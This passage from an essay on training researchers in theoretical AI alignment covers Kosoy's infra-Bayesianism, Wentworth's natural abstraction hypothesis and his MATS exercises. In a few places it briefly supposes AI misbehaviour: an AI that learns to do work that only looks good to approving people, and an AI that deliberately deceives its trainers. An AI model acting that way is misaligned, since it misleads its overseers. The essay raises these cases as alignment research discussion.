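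A credal set allows a hypothesis to be partial. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero, leaving the odd ones unspecified. Its credal set contains every distribution that makes the even bits zero, including distributions in which the odd bits are too complicated for any computer to predict. An infra-Bayesian agent starts with a prior over many such hypotheses, much as a Bayesian does. To value a plan, it finds the plan's worst case under each hypothesis and averages these, weighted by the prior. If the world fits one of the partial hypotheses, the agent can learn that and use it without having to understand the rest.

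The worst case matters most when something is working against the agent. In another of Gelb's examples, a very good predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. The answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob, a Bayesian, may bet on the answer, winning 1.1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. He assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, so each bet looks worth 0.05 on average, and he bets.

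But Omega knows the true answers and what Bob would say to each question. Bob would be right about both only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. So Bob loses three times in four and averages 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 per round. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose questions. Her worst case is a loss if she bets and zero if she refuses, so she refuses.

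### Keeping a plan after new evidence

Credal sets also have a serious problem. Kosoy told Filan that the obvious way to update one is to update each distribution in it separately, but that an agent that does this can abandon its own plans.

For example, suppose someone flips this coin twice, and its chance of heads, p, is the same both times. If the first flip is tails, the agent gets 10 and the game ends. If it is heads, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a bet that pays 10 if the second flip is also heads. Before the first flip, the plan to bet is worth 10(1 − p) + 10p², and the plan to take the 4 is worth 10(1 − p) + 4p.

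| Chance of heads, p | Plan to bet after heads | Plan to take 4 after heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Worst case over the whole range | 7.5 | 6.4 |

The agent plans to bet, and the first flip comes up heads. The flip doesn't change any coin's chance of heads, so updating each coin in the range separately leaves the range at 0.3 to 0.6. The bet's worst case is now 3, so the agent takes the 4. By its own earlier calculation, it has switched from a plan worth 7.5 to one worth 6.4.

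While the agent was planning, a coin that rarely lands heads posed little risk, because it would probably have given the agent 10 on the first flip. Once heads comes up, the simple update leaves out that likely gain, and the same coin becomes the worst case.

Infradistributions fix the problem by storing two more numbers for each possible coin. One is a scale factor, the probability that this coin would have led to the present situation, here p. The other is a constant, the value that the agent expected from situations that didn't arise, here 10(1 − p). The bet is now worth p × 10p + 10(1 − p), as it was at the planning stage, and the agent keeps to its plan. Sets of ordinary distributions can't store these two numbers, so Kosoy and Appel needed a more general object.

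She prefers to describe the same object as a rule that assigns an expected value to every possible payoff. Under an ordinary probability distribution, two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values, but under an infradistribution they can be worth more. With the coin above, a bet paying 10 on heads is worth 3 and a bet paying 10 on tails is worth 4, but someone who holds both is certain to get 10. Mathematicians call such rules concave, and learning to work with them takes some functional analysis.

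With this repair, an infra-Bayesian agent needs more than the observation that a Bayesian needs to update. It also has to know what it stood to gain in situations that it now knows didn't happen. This may seem irrational, and decision theorists have a well-known puzzle about it called counterfactual mugging. A predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it gives you $1 million, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gains $499,950 on average. Kosoy's agent pays, while an agent that considers only its present situation refuses once it sees heads.

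The apprentice also learns how to represent the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take a second box containing $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers every possible prediction, but treats a wrong one as infinitely good for itself. Since the agent always plans for the worst case, it ignores wrong predictions, so taking one box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000. Kosoy admitted that this started as an ad hoc trick, and she and Appel later replaced the infinite reward with a formal way to represent an event as impossible.

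The method doesn't cover every such problem. Suppose the closed box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects you to take just that box on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects you to take both boxes, it leaves the box empty, so you never see it full and the prediction is never tested. Kosoy and Appel call the condition that rules out such cases pseudocausality. Trainees have to learn where this condition applies, because a large class of decision problems depends on it.

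### What regret bounds are for

Much of the work in the agenda consists of proving regret bounds. Regret is the difference between what a learning agent earns and what it would have earned if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. A regret bound limits how fast this difference can grow.

For example, Kosoy has derived a bound for a type of bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Total regret over n rounds grows roughly as √n. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000 rounds, so average regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The bound can be used to calculate how quickly the agent learns nearly everything it needs.

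These bounds matter for alignment because people may one day want to prove that an AI will behave acceptably in an environment that nobody can describe completely. This has been difficult to do with other theories of limited reasoners. Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering* (2022), compared infra-Bayesianism with logical induction, an earlier theory of how a bounded reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Logical induction limits how badly an agent predicts, but he thought it was hard to get from there to a limit on how badly it decides. The limit on bad decisions matters much more for safety.

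An infra-Bayesian bound is easier to satisfy than an ordinary one, though, because the comparison is with the worst case of the true hypothesis. An agent that knows only that the coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6 has no regret if it takes the 4 every time. If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the agent earns 4,000 over 1,000 rounds and still satisfies the bound, although betting would have earned about 6,000. It could do better if it saw the flips and its prior also contained a narrower hypothesis, such as a chance between 0.55 and 0.6. The guarantee is only as useful as the hypotheses in the prior, and finding a rich set of hypotheses that an agent can also learn efficiently is one of the agenda's main open problems.

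### Learning the framework without a mentor

Kosoy and Appel began publishing the original sequence of posts in August 2020. LessWrong lists reading times of 82 minutes for the first three posts and another two and a half hours for the separate proofs published with them. Those times assume an ordinary reading speed, but functional analysis takes longer to read. Demski worked through the three posts carefully and went back to his notes more than once, but in March 2022 he still wasn't fluent enough to apply the ideas in his own research.

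He thought others had fared worse. Several people had told him they had "bounced off" the material, and he was tempted to conclude that nearly everybody did. His job offer was for someone who could understand all the mathematics, re-explain it from the ground up, and help produce a textbook and exercises. Morgan Rogers passed the offer on to other category theorists in *Infrabayesianism* (2022), observing that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could use. One reader with a mathematical background replied to the offer that he couldn't tell whether it was worth his time without already knowing what the theory was about. According to a later reply, somebody got the job.

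Exercises and a video series introducing infra-Bayesianism to beginners came out in September 2022, and readers published at least six other explanations between 2021 and 2023. Shimi wrote one of the first, more than a year before he opened Refine. In March 2023 Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. Kosoy's recorded lectures present the same material as she taught it to her Winter 2024 scholars. The lectures leave out topics including agents that reason about their own thinking, and infra-Bayesian physicalism, which concerns agents that are part of the physical world.

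The most orderly introduction is now *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part sequence that Gelb published between May and December 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on agent foundations, originally commissioned it. Gelb first explains the motivation for the theory, then teaches ordinary reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. She introduces credal sets in the third part, applies them to decisions over many steps in the fourth, and covers the more general objects and the puzzles about predictors in the fifth.

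This order is better for beginners, who can get quite far with intervals like 0.3 to 0.6 before meeting anything stranger, but it took more than five years to appear. For most of that time, a newcomer who wanted to learn the theory properly was much better off knowing Kosoy or Appel. That is a good argument for apprenticeship, since the people who understand an unfinished theory are often the only usable source for learning it. It also means the theory could become hard to learn if those people stop teaching.

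A specialist can also miss an old result, as Marek's generalist did, if it belongs to a neighboring field. When Kosoy had the idea, she had read little about imprecise probability, the existing study of sets of distributions. In the comments on the job offer, one of the two inventors explained that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993, and that the main novelty was the combination with reinforcement learning.

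### How long it takes to reach an open question

Nobody seems to have published a count of the hours this training takes, but several people have described parts of it. In early 2025, *Announcement*, by Gergely Szucs and Kōshin, offered an online course for people with the mathematical ability of an undergraduate math major. Szucs, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy for two years, had written a set of problems for a workshop the previous summer. He and Kōshin wanted a course that would teach people enough to solve them, but realized it would be quite long, so they tried six weeks at four hours a week. Those 24 hours covered classical learning theory, the groundwork that comes before any infra-Bayesianism.

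Kosoy's programs were meant for people further along, typically doctoral students or postdocs. Her 2025 plan allowed three months to learn the agenda and complete a project from her list. Her first MATS scholars started in November 2022, and the post on logic that some of them wrote came out in July 2023. Szucs published a short piece from a research sprint in February 2023 and, a year later, a long one on how to interpret quantum mechanics within infra-Bayesian physicalism.

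A reasonable estimate is that someone with research-level mathematics needs three to eight months to do something useful on a question Kosoy has posed, and a year or more to pursue a substantial question. Someone starting from an undergraduate degree would also need to learn to prove new theorems, which usually takes several years. The estimate is based on people who finished and published something, so it is probably too optimistic for a typical applicant. Demski's experience suggests someone studying alone could take much longer.

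By this estimate, three months is about long enough for an apprentice to do one well-chosen piece of work. Refine gave its participants the same amount of time to find a new direction, which requires much more progress.

### What the scholars produced

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) started from an idea that Kosoy had outlined in a short post. An infra-Bayesian agent needs some way to favor simple hypotheses. With a formal language for writing hypotheses down, it could give more weight to those with short descriptions. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, similarly gives more weight to hypotheses expressed by shorter computer programs.

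In the language Kosoy had in mind, each statement corresponds to a set of distributions. "A and B" corresponds to the distributions in both sets. "A or B" corresponds to the two sets combined, plus all mixtures of their members, which makes the result convex. If A is the claim that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, and B is the claim that it is between 0.5 and 0.8, then "A and B" means 0.5 to 0.6 and "A or B" means 0.3 to 0.8.

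This logic is weaker than ordinary logic. Suppose A, B and C are claims about a coin's probability of heads: A is that it lies between 0.3 and 0.4, B that it lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and C that it is exactly 0.5. "A or B" includes the gap between the two ranges, so it covers 0.3 to 0.7, and "C and (A or B)" is true of a fair coin. But "(C and A) or (C and B)" is a contradiction, because C overlaps with neither A nor B. In ordinary logic the two statements would be equivalent.

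The scholars wanted a higher-order version, in which one could also make statements about statements. For this they needed a semantics, a mathematical setting in which every operation of the language behaves properly. In the most natural candidate, small changes to the inputs should produce only small changes to the result, but "and" doesn't always work this way. In the coin example, if A is 0.3 to 0.5 and B is 0.5 to 0.8, "A and B" means exactly 0.5. If the bottom of B rises even slightly, the two claims contradict each other.

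Kosoy had already mentioned this difficulty in the outline. The scholars tried several other settings and reported that they "fail to find something that works". They couldn't say whether the obstacle was a technicality or a sign of something deeper. A version restricted to first-order statements about finite sets does work and was enough for all their examples.

The post offers some encouraging evidence for apprenticeship. The problem was precise, people who had joined the agenda months earlier could work on it, and the next person knows which settings to avoid. Refine aimed for the same kind of productive mistake. But although Kosoy knew the framework well enough to supply a good question, nobody yet had the answer, and her knowledge didn't make the problem solvable in the time they had.

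Kosoy's other scholars produced varied results. Cataltepe's paper on automata has proofs that others can use. David Matolcsi studied the framework closely and then published a mostly critical review of it. In *Agent Foundations Track in MATS*, an advertisement for the winter of 2023–24, Kosoy linked to three pieces of work by her first cohort and said that the most impressive was still unpublished. She also said that one scholar now had a long-term position on the agenda. She chose these examples to attract applicants and didn't say how many scholars there had been, so they don't give a success rate.

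### Kosoy's group today

Kosoy now leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her undated funding request, lists the team as herself and Appel. The group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, funded by ARIA (a British government research agency), MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. She asked for enough to hire and train a third researcher for about a year, but the request raised nothing.

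Research on the agenda continues. In April 2025 Kosoy announced *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a paper on what she calls infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory, and that June she announced another on ambiguous online learning. Outside interest is harder to judge. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites two parts of Gelb's sequence, so the newer teaching material is reaching people who write papers. The result in its title is not very surprising, because infra-Bayesian agents are designed for worst-case robustness.

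Kosoy planned to train two to four people in the summer of 2025, with weekly calls, stipends and a two-week workshop, but she canceled the program for lack of funding and sent applicants to the PIBBSS fellowship. PIBBSS was set up to bring in researchers from other disciplines, but it now hosts the most agenda-bound training in the field. Kosoy was one of its mentors for the summer of 2026. Her fellows were again to choose from her list of projects, and the best might get a paid research fellowship at CORAL afterwards if there was money for it.

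Kosoy is also a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, where her research is the same as her work for CORAL. She had worked as a software engineer for over 15 years and was about four years into alignment research when she and Appel published infra-Bayesianism. She runs the clearest apprenticeship in theoretical alignment, but she invented her framework without having served one in the field, and she is now training in an older discipline.

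## Teaching general skills inside an agenda

Kosoy's trainees must study her mathematics for months before they can add to it. John Wentworth has an equally ambitious theory, but when he began training people in 2022, he mostly taught them how to do research on any problem. They practiced keeping an example in mind, looking at a system in a useful way, and turning a hunch into a statement that somebody could prove.

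### Which facts still matter far away

Wentworth's theory starts from ordinary physics. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he describes balls bouncing around a box without losing energy, which is also how physicists model a simple gas. A one-liter box of helium at room temperature and normal pressure holds about 2.5 × 10²² atoms. Each atom needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, so a full description takes about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers.

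Someone outside a box of gas can predict nearly everything they care about from three quantities: the total energy, the number of atoms and the volume. For example, the pressure on the walls is two-thirds of the energy divided by the volume, however the atoms are arranged. If the atoms in a one-litre box have a total energy of 152 joules, the pressure is about 101,000 pascals, which is normal air pressure.

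The other details stop mattering because the motion is chaotic. Suppose a small uncertainty about an atom's position grows tenfold with each collision. An uncertainty of a billionth of the atom's width then grows to the atom's full width after nine collisions. A helium atom in this box collides billions of times a second, so almost immediately nobody can say where any atom is. The energy, the number of atoms and the volume stay the same throughout.

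More generally, let X be every detail of a system, Y something far away, and S a short summary of X. The summary is good enough if P(Y | X) = P(Y | S), which means someone who knows S can't predict Y any better by learning the rest of X. For a gear in a gearbox, S is one number, its angle of rotation.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most physical systems have such summaries, that these are the concepts people use every day, such as trees and cars, and that very different minds would learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth thinks the first two claims need experiments, and he hopes to prove theorems about the third.

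The natural abstraction hypothesis matters for alignment because people want an AI to care about things like trees and other people, and nobody knows how to define either in terms of atoms. If the hypothesis is true, an AI will probably have a concept of a tree close to ours, and researchers could find that concept and refer to it. Wentworth wants to build a "thermometer" for abstractions, an algorithm that could take any environment and output its abstractions in a standard form.

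Commenters on *testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* raised several objections. One pointed out that people have nearly identical brains and still form different concepts in different cultures and academic fields. Another thought that trees might be a natural abstraction but doubted that justice would be, since our idea of justice probably depends on instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. A third described traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand the navigators, who had just as much trouble understanding maps.

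Wentworth agreed that people's needs affect which abstractions they use. For example, a tribe near the equator may never need the concept of snow. But he thinks the possible abstractions are well separated, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow can't have slightly different ones. He also agreed that an abstraction can depend on what else exists. If a single tree were all that remained of the earth, much of its DNA would tell you nothing about anything far away. If there were many similar trees, the same DNA would be a useful summary.

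This is a good answer for snow but less convincing for justice, and human values seem more like justice than snow.

Wentworth's progress was uneven. In *The Plan*, from late 2021, he expected to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. In December 2022, in *The Plan* (2022), he reported that this "basically didn't happen", although the theory had gone faster than he expected. Attempts to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, had failed, but a related experiment on an image-generating network had worked well. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, formally proved several of his results and criticized the agenda's progress, relevance to alignment and research methods. Wentworth largely accepted that several of the agenda's key claims lacked theoretical support.

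So his agenda could have used apprentices in 2022 as much as Kosoy's could. His view of the field probably explains why he didn't train people as apprentices. He thought alignment researchers didn't yet know which questions to ask, which approximations work, what they could safely ignore, or how to break the problem into parts. He expected this to change within about five years, but he saw more than one way it could happen. That view is a good reason to teach people how to find questions before giving them a list.

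### Research as a search for information

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth treats research as a search through an enormous number of possible theories, very few of which are true or useful. Each bit of information can rule out half of the remaining theories, so picking one out of a million takes about 20 bits. He asks where researchers get this information.

Experiments provide a lot of information, but only to someone who knows what to look at. A system with 30 on-off features has over a billion possible states, too many to test. Theory helps by suggesting which few features matter. Wentworth's example is the invention of the transistor, as told by the writer Jason Crawford. Researchers noticed semiconductors doing something odd, proposed a theory, and built a device based on it. The device didn't work as predicted, so they had something new to explain.

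Few people are good at both theory and experiment, so Wentworth put his trainees in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". Eli Tyre's word combines "distiller", someone who explains other people's research clearly, with "facilitator". Tyre had in mind people who could both write explanations and help others work through disagreements.

The facilitator's job is based on a claim, which Wentworth credits to Nate Soares of MIRI, that at most two people can work together on turning a vague idea into mathematics, and the second is there to help. The helper asks for examples and repeats the idea back, but doesn't suggest solutions or point out flaws, because a listener with opinions can easily replace a vague idea with a different one. Shimi did almost the reverse at Refine, where he discussed the assumptions and failures of each idea with its inventor. Both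 approaches could be useful at different stages of an idea.

Wentworth set the team size at three because he thinks somebody in a larger group always ends up watching. Everyone was supposed to try everything, but the theorist had to make sure the mathematics got done. He found theorists the hardest to recognize, because people who hope to do theory are usually bad at explaining their ideas. Kosoy avoids this difficulty by asking for proofs, but she may miss people whose main strength is thinking of good definitions.

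### Exercises to try with a partner

In the prototypical examples exercise, a trainee reads the abstract of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the trainee describes something concrete that it could be about, guessing instead of looking up every term. A partner complains whenever the example is too vague. Wentworth says that "approximately 100% of people" don't complain enough. The pair then does the same with an argument that one of them explains aloud.

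In the late 2022 version, trainees started with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous function from a disk to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Rotating the disk a quarter turn leaves the center in place. Shrinking it to half its size and sliding it right until it touches the original disk's edge leaves only the rightmost point in place. The theorem requires the disk to include its edge, because without the edge that rightmost point is missing and the second function moves every point.

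In the framing exercise, a trainee takes a concept such as stable equilibrium, finds three examples unlike any they have thought of before, and asks what the concept suggests is interesting about each one. One example might be supermarket checkout lines, which tend to even out because shoppers avoid the longest one. Thinking of the lines as an equilibrium raises the questions of how large a disturbance they can absorb and what happens if shoppers can't see all of them. Wentworth also suggests trying the exercise with addition, information channels, optimization, competition and agents. He thinks that when people fail to apply mathematics, it is usually because they don't notice that a situation calls for it. He also thinks unusual examples show which parts of a concept are essential.

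Fast experiment design means finding a quick way to look at a system instead of testing one hypothesis. A yes-or-no test provides at most one bit of information, while a good measurement might answer your question and also reveal something you hadn't thought to ask about.

For example, suppose a tiny model has two adjustable weights, a and b, and its error is (a + b − 1)². You could ask whether changing a makes the model worse, and the answer would be yes. You could also calculate how sharply the error curves in every direction. The table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has the number 2 in all four places, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The 4 means that the error curves sharply when both weights rise together. The 0 means that raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the error unchanged, which the yes-or-no question would not have revealed. Wentworth said this exercise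 depended heavily on his own feedback, so other teachers may find it hard to run.

The last of these exercises is the game tree of alignment, in which a group lists strategies for making AI safe, how each could fail, how to patch the failures, and how the patches could fail. For example, rewarding an AI when people approve of its work could fail because the AI learns to do work that only looks good. A second AI could explain what the first is really doing, but its explanation might use concepts that don't match ours. On another branch, the strategy is to forbid the AI to cause harm, but its concept of harm may not match ours either.

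When the tree gets too big to handle, the group looks for problems that keep coming up. Here, both branches lead to ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones. In the summer of 2022, about 15 people built one tree as a nested list, and many complained that it was unmanageable. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos but suggested better organization and people whose only job was to find flaws.

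Natural abstractions is an attempt to solve ontology identification. Wentworth says the exercise leads people to ontology identification because the problem is central. He says two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, reached it by very different paths, Christiano within months of adopting a similar method of proposing and breaking strategies. This is limited evidence, since it covers only three people in a small community who can read each other's posts. But the exercise lets a trainee see why the mentor works on his problem, which a list of open questions doesn't.

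### From a party to a formal claim

In the conjecture workshop, one person tries to turn an intuitive argument into a mathematical claim while a partner asks questions. Wentworth gives loose steps and a running example:

1. Tell a concrete story. A host wants ten people, who could all be doing different things, in one room on one night.
2. Make a concrete claim. The ten invitations have to agree. If half of them give a different time and place, there won't be a party.
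3. State the claim generally. To steer part of the world into a small set of outcomes, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction".
4. Say formally what each thing in the claim is, and what the claim says about it.
5. "Wiggle" the example. Check that whatever can vary in the story can also vary in the mathematics, and the reverse.

During the first two steps, the partner keeps asking for physical examples. In the third step, the partner makes the speaker repeat the claim slowly, names each important thing in it, and asks what kind of thing it is. If anything is still vague after the fourth step, they start again.

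In Wentworth's formal version, many of the host's actions must rank near the top of the available options by E[log P′(X)], where X is how the night turns out, P′ is a probability distribution over nights when the party succeeds, and E is an average over everything the host is unsure about. An action ranks high if it tends to lead to nights that look like successful ones.

Some invented numbers can turn this into a provable claim. Suppose each guest could be in any of eight places and goes wherever the invitation says. On successful nights, each guest is at the host's apartment with probability 0.93 and at each of the other seven places with probability 0.01, independently of the other guests. In base-2 logarithms, an invitation to the apartment scores log 0.93 ≈ −0.1, and an invitation to anywhere else scores log 0.01 ≈ −6.6. The guests are independent, so their scores add. Ten correct invitations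 score about −1, and replacing a correct one with a wrong one lowers the total by about 6.5.

If the host's plan scores at least −20, at most two of the ten invitations can be wrong, because two wrong invitations bring the total to about −14 and three bring it to about −21. So at least eight must name the apartment. Assuming that the plan does well therefore lets us conclude that most of its actions point the same way.

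The fifth step shows a problem with this. In the story, the host could move the party to a bar and change all ten invitations, and it would still be a good party. The formula gives that plan −66 because P′ only includes parties at the apartment. The obvious fix is to let P′ include parties at any of the eight places with equal probability. A plan that sends everyone to the same place then scores about −4, whichever place it is, while a plan that sends five guests to one place and five to another scores about −36.

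But the individual invitations no longer have their own scores. The best place to send the tenth guest is wherever the other nine are going, so it doesn't make sense to rank one invitation without knowing the others. The host's original remark that the invitations have to agree with each other was closer to the truth than the first formula. The pair have to look for a way to say that about a whole set of actions.

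### How the exercises went in late 2022

*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes a version of the program that met online four days a week, usually for about an hour. Rohan, the participant who wrote it, did best with exercises that asked him to write or define something. He was excited by an assignment to learn and explain a mathematical topic slightly beyond his grasp, but he spent the week learning about transformers and didn't finish the explanation. He also liked having a partner describe what they pictured while reading his draft, and he planned to repeat an exercise Wentworth had adapted from Soares, writing down everything he knew about a subject in one long document.

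The experiment week was too hard for Rohan and some others. They had to train a small network to recognize handwritten digits, calculate the curvature of its error as in the two-weight example, and work out what they had measured. He didn't get very far on either day. Wentworth later recorded lectures on applied linear algebra that covered some of what the group had found confusing.

Rohan also had trouble with exercises that needed more background than he had. In one, trainees had to write a program for a computer of unlimited speed that would, for example, find the goals of a neural network. He couldn't think how to start, so he never ran into the obstacles the exercise was meant to reveal. The game tree was difficult to do quickly without knowing the main alignment proposals and their weaknesses by heart. In another exercise, trainees looked for real-world evidence about an alignment strategy.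 The best example compared AI debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with jury trials. Wentworth thought the mistakes juries make were a bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate first. He couldn't find comparisons this good for some other strategies.

Wentworth replied that many exercises probably needed more time. He said the conjecture workshop was the only one he had got wrong in a deeper way. He had run it before with people chosen differently, and this group needed different help. He should have stressed that a conjecture usually has two sets of properties, those you assume and those you derive from them. In the party example, a trainee who stopped too soon would have written down the scoring formula without claiming anything about the invitations.

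A practiced mathematician wouldn't need to hear this, and Kosoy would probably have rejected an applicant who did. So the exercises seem to cover general subjects but require specific preparation. People got the most out of them when they already knew some linear algebra, some alignment proposals, or what a theorem looks like.

### What his scholars worked on

Little of the published work by Wentworth's scholars was on natural abstractions themselves. During a 2022 research sprint, he gave every team the same informal argument to make precise. The argument was that if a neural network can store its training data using fewer of its weights, the rest can vary without increasing the error much, so the error should have a broad, flat minimum. The two-weight model is a very small example. The data fix only the sum of the weights, so the error stays the same when the weights change but their sum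 does not.

This question came from Wentworth's agenda. In his 2021 plan, the next major task after abstraction was to explain why evolution and machine learning tend to find broad optima, and what follows from that. The sprint was closer to apprenticeship than the workshops were, since the mentor chose the problem and already believed a particular answer. After eight days, one team reported in *Broad Basins and Data Compression* that it had made some progress but that "probably none of it is new to people who have studied this area".

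Another team's work was closer to natural abstractions. *translating between latent spaces* tries to define when a model contains a given concept, then looks for similar concepts in different models. This resembles the experiments Wentworth had proposed on whether different minds learn the same abstractions. Other scholars worked on different topics. While Thomas was a scholar in the 2022 program, he and his co-author Eli wrote most of *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey of the field.

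The agenda has remained small. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, estimates that one to ten people work on it full-time. Wentworth's training may have produced good researchers, but it doesn't seem to have brought many people to his own agenda.

### Handing the training on

Wentworth was pleased with the program anyway. He had guessed that newcomers typically needed about five years to get past the same few bad ideas that everyone starts with, and in the 2022 edition of *The Plan* he estimated that his training saved participants at least three of those years. This was his impression of his own trainees, with no comparison group. He had also written that he didn't know whether the workshops taught skills that last.

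He thought the program could now grow, and he hoped to hand most of the training to others. The program and a large number of conferences had taken time from his own research. Mentors like Kosoy get back some of the time they spend on training when an apprentice proves something useful to them, but a trainee who learns to find her own problems may never contribute to her mentor's agenda.

Wentworth had trainees practice predicting how he would respond to their ideas, which he called training a "shoulder John", and he invited the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to be the subject of one session. He wanted them to keep these imagined critics separate from their own opinions. He thought the exercise was too demanding for most groups to copy. It was the part of the program most like an apprenticeship, although the trainees were learning a mentor's judgment rather than his theory.

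The year of training he would have preferred also included a lot of technical study and practice on famous hard problems, such as finding a fast way to factor large numbers or proving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved puzzle about a simple rule for generating sequences of whole numbers. He had spent at least a month on each of these, and he insisted that trainees try to solve such a problem outright instead of just making progress. Nearly everyone will fail, but he thought they would learn to look for deep insight instead of applying the standard tools from an undergraduate degree.

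Programs in 2025 and 2026 continued to mix the two kinds of training. The MATS theory track for autumn 2026 is closest to Wentworth's version, since it pairs each scholar with a mentor but its stated aim is to develop breadth and taste as well as depth. The summer 2026 PIBBSS fellowship combined both kinds, with Kosoy among its mentors. An earlier agent foundations fellowship, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, left at least some room for disagreement with an established agenda. A conversation there with Alex Altair and other fellows inspired *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of Wentworth's hypothesis.

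## Is the field short of ideas or of people to carry them out?

Wentworth taught people to find questions because he thought the field didn't yet know which ones to ask. Kosoy already had more questions than people to work on them. The field should train people to find research directions if it lacks good ones, or train apprentices if it lacks workers.

In November 2025, Simon Lermen, who had been a scholar in two MATS cohorts, discussed a complaint that the program's scholars were getting worse. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, he suggested that people who understood AI risk deeply but had no technical skill were worth more than skilled people who didn't understand it. A commenter disagreed, saying this might have been true early on, when the field needed people who could compare the main alignment strategies, but now "most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can execute". The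 commenter added that research had also become harder to carry out because it involved more complex training setups.

Another commenter replied that senior researchers have always had more ideas than time, and one of them had published a list of spare projects more than three years earlier. A long list doesn't help much if every project on it follows from similar beliefs. The same commenter had seen a third to a half of the projects in one MATS cohort go into a single kind of interpretability, and thought the field would be worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers there. Somebody else asked what counts as a good idea. If it means one likely to solve alignment, there seem to be very few.

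The two sides partly mean different things by "ideas". A senior researcher can easily have thirty ideas that each deserve three months of work, but none that would make a superhuman AI safe. The two sides disagree about whether enough of these smaller projects will add up to a solution.

Wentworth thinks adding people won't solve the problem. He had expected the field to settle on the right questions within about five years, but in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) he called that hope "basically dead". He compared most AI safety researchers to the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. On this view, new researchers will only do more work on the problems that are easy to study. Both sides have a stake in the answer, though, since Wentworth's own agenda is among those he thinks people neglect, and the mentors who say the field needs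 more people are the ones who would get them.

The commenter who saw a shortage of workers was thinking mainly of experiments. In theoretical work, it is harder to separate having an idea from carrying it out. Kosoy's scholars had a precise question about infra-Bayesian logic and still got stuck for lack of an idea. So even an agenda full of "shovel-ready" projects needs people who can come up with their own ideas, though perhaps smaller ones than Shimi was looking for.

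There may also be fewer places to learn this. One commenter on Lermen's page counted six mentors in an early MATS cohort who were trying to understand what agency is, including Kosoy and Wentworth. A larger, recent cohort had five mentors in a track called "Agency", but as far as the commenter could tell, only two of them worked on that question.

### How many approaches are enough

In April 2023, Roman Leventov, a former software engineer, published *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, in which he argued that MATS should teach much more philosophy of science, a view close to Shimi's. But Shimi had called for "far more" conceptual approaches. In the discussion under the letter, Leventov argued that five to seven were probably enough, and perhaps fewer, because the field had few resources and little time.

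Leventov thinks of the approaches as a portfolio in which each covers part of the complexity of human values. He expects that more than three or four sound approaches would cover almost all of it, and that it wouldn't matter much which ones. He would therefore put most people on existing approaches, which already have momentum and which AI companies are more likely to use. But he wants as much originality as possible on other problems, such as how to govern a world that already has very capable AI.

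For example, suppose each approach prevents half of the ways an AI could go wrong, independently of the others. Four approaches together would miss about 6% of them, and seven would miss less than 1%, so an eighth would add little. But if every existing approach fails when an AI deliberately deceives the people training it, and such deception accounts for a tenth of the ways it could go wrong, the field will still miss that tenth however many similar approaches it adds. Leventov's argument requires the approaches to have different gaps, while Shimi's is strongest if they share one.

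A MATS director replied that the program didn't try to maximize originality, and cared about breadth and depth as well. The director personally disagreed with Shimi less than Leventov did, and saw some chance that the field would need a radically new way of aligning AI. One worry was that a developer who used the whole portfolio would end up with a weaker system than a careless competitor. Leventov put the chance that this concern was valid at about 10%.

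A ten percent chance that the whole portfolio fails is large, so someone who accepted all of Leventov's estimates could still reasonably pay a few people to look for something new.

### Dividing ten researchers between two approaches

The philosopher Philip Kitcher modeled this kind of question mathematically in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined scientists choosing between two methods of finding the structure of an important molecule. If each picks the method more likely to work, they will all pick the same one, although the group would do better if some picked the other.

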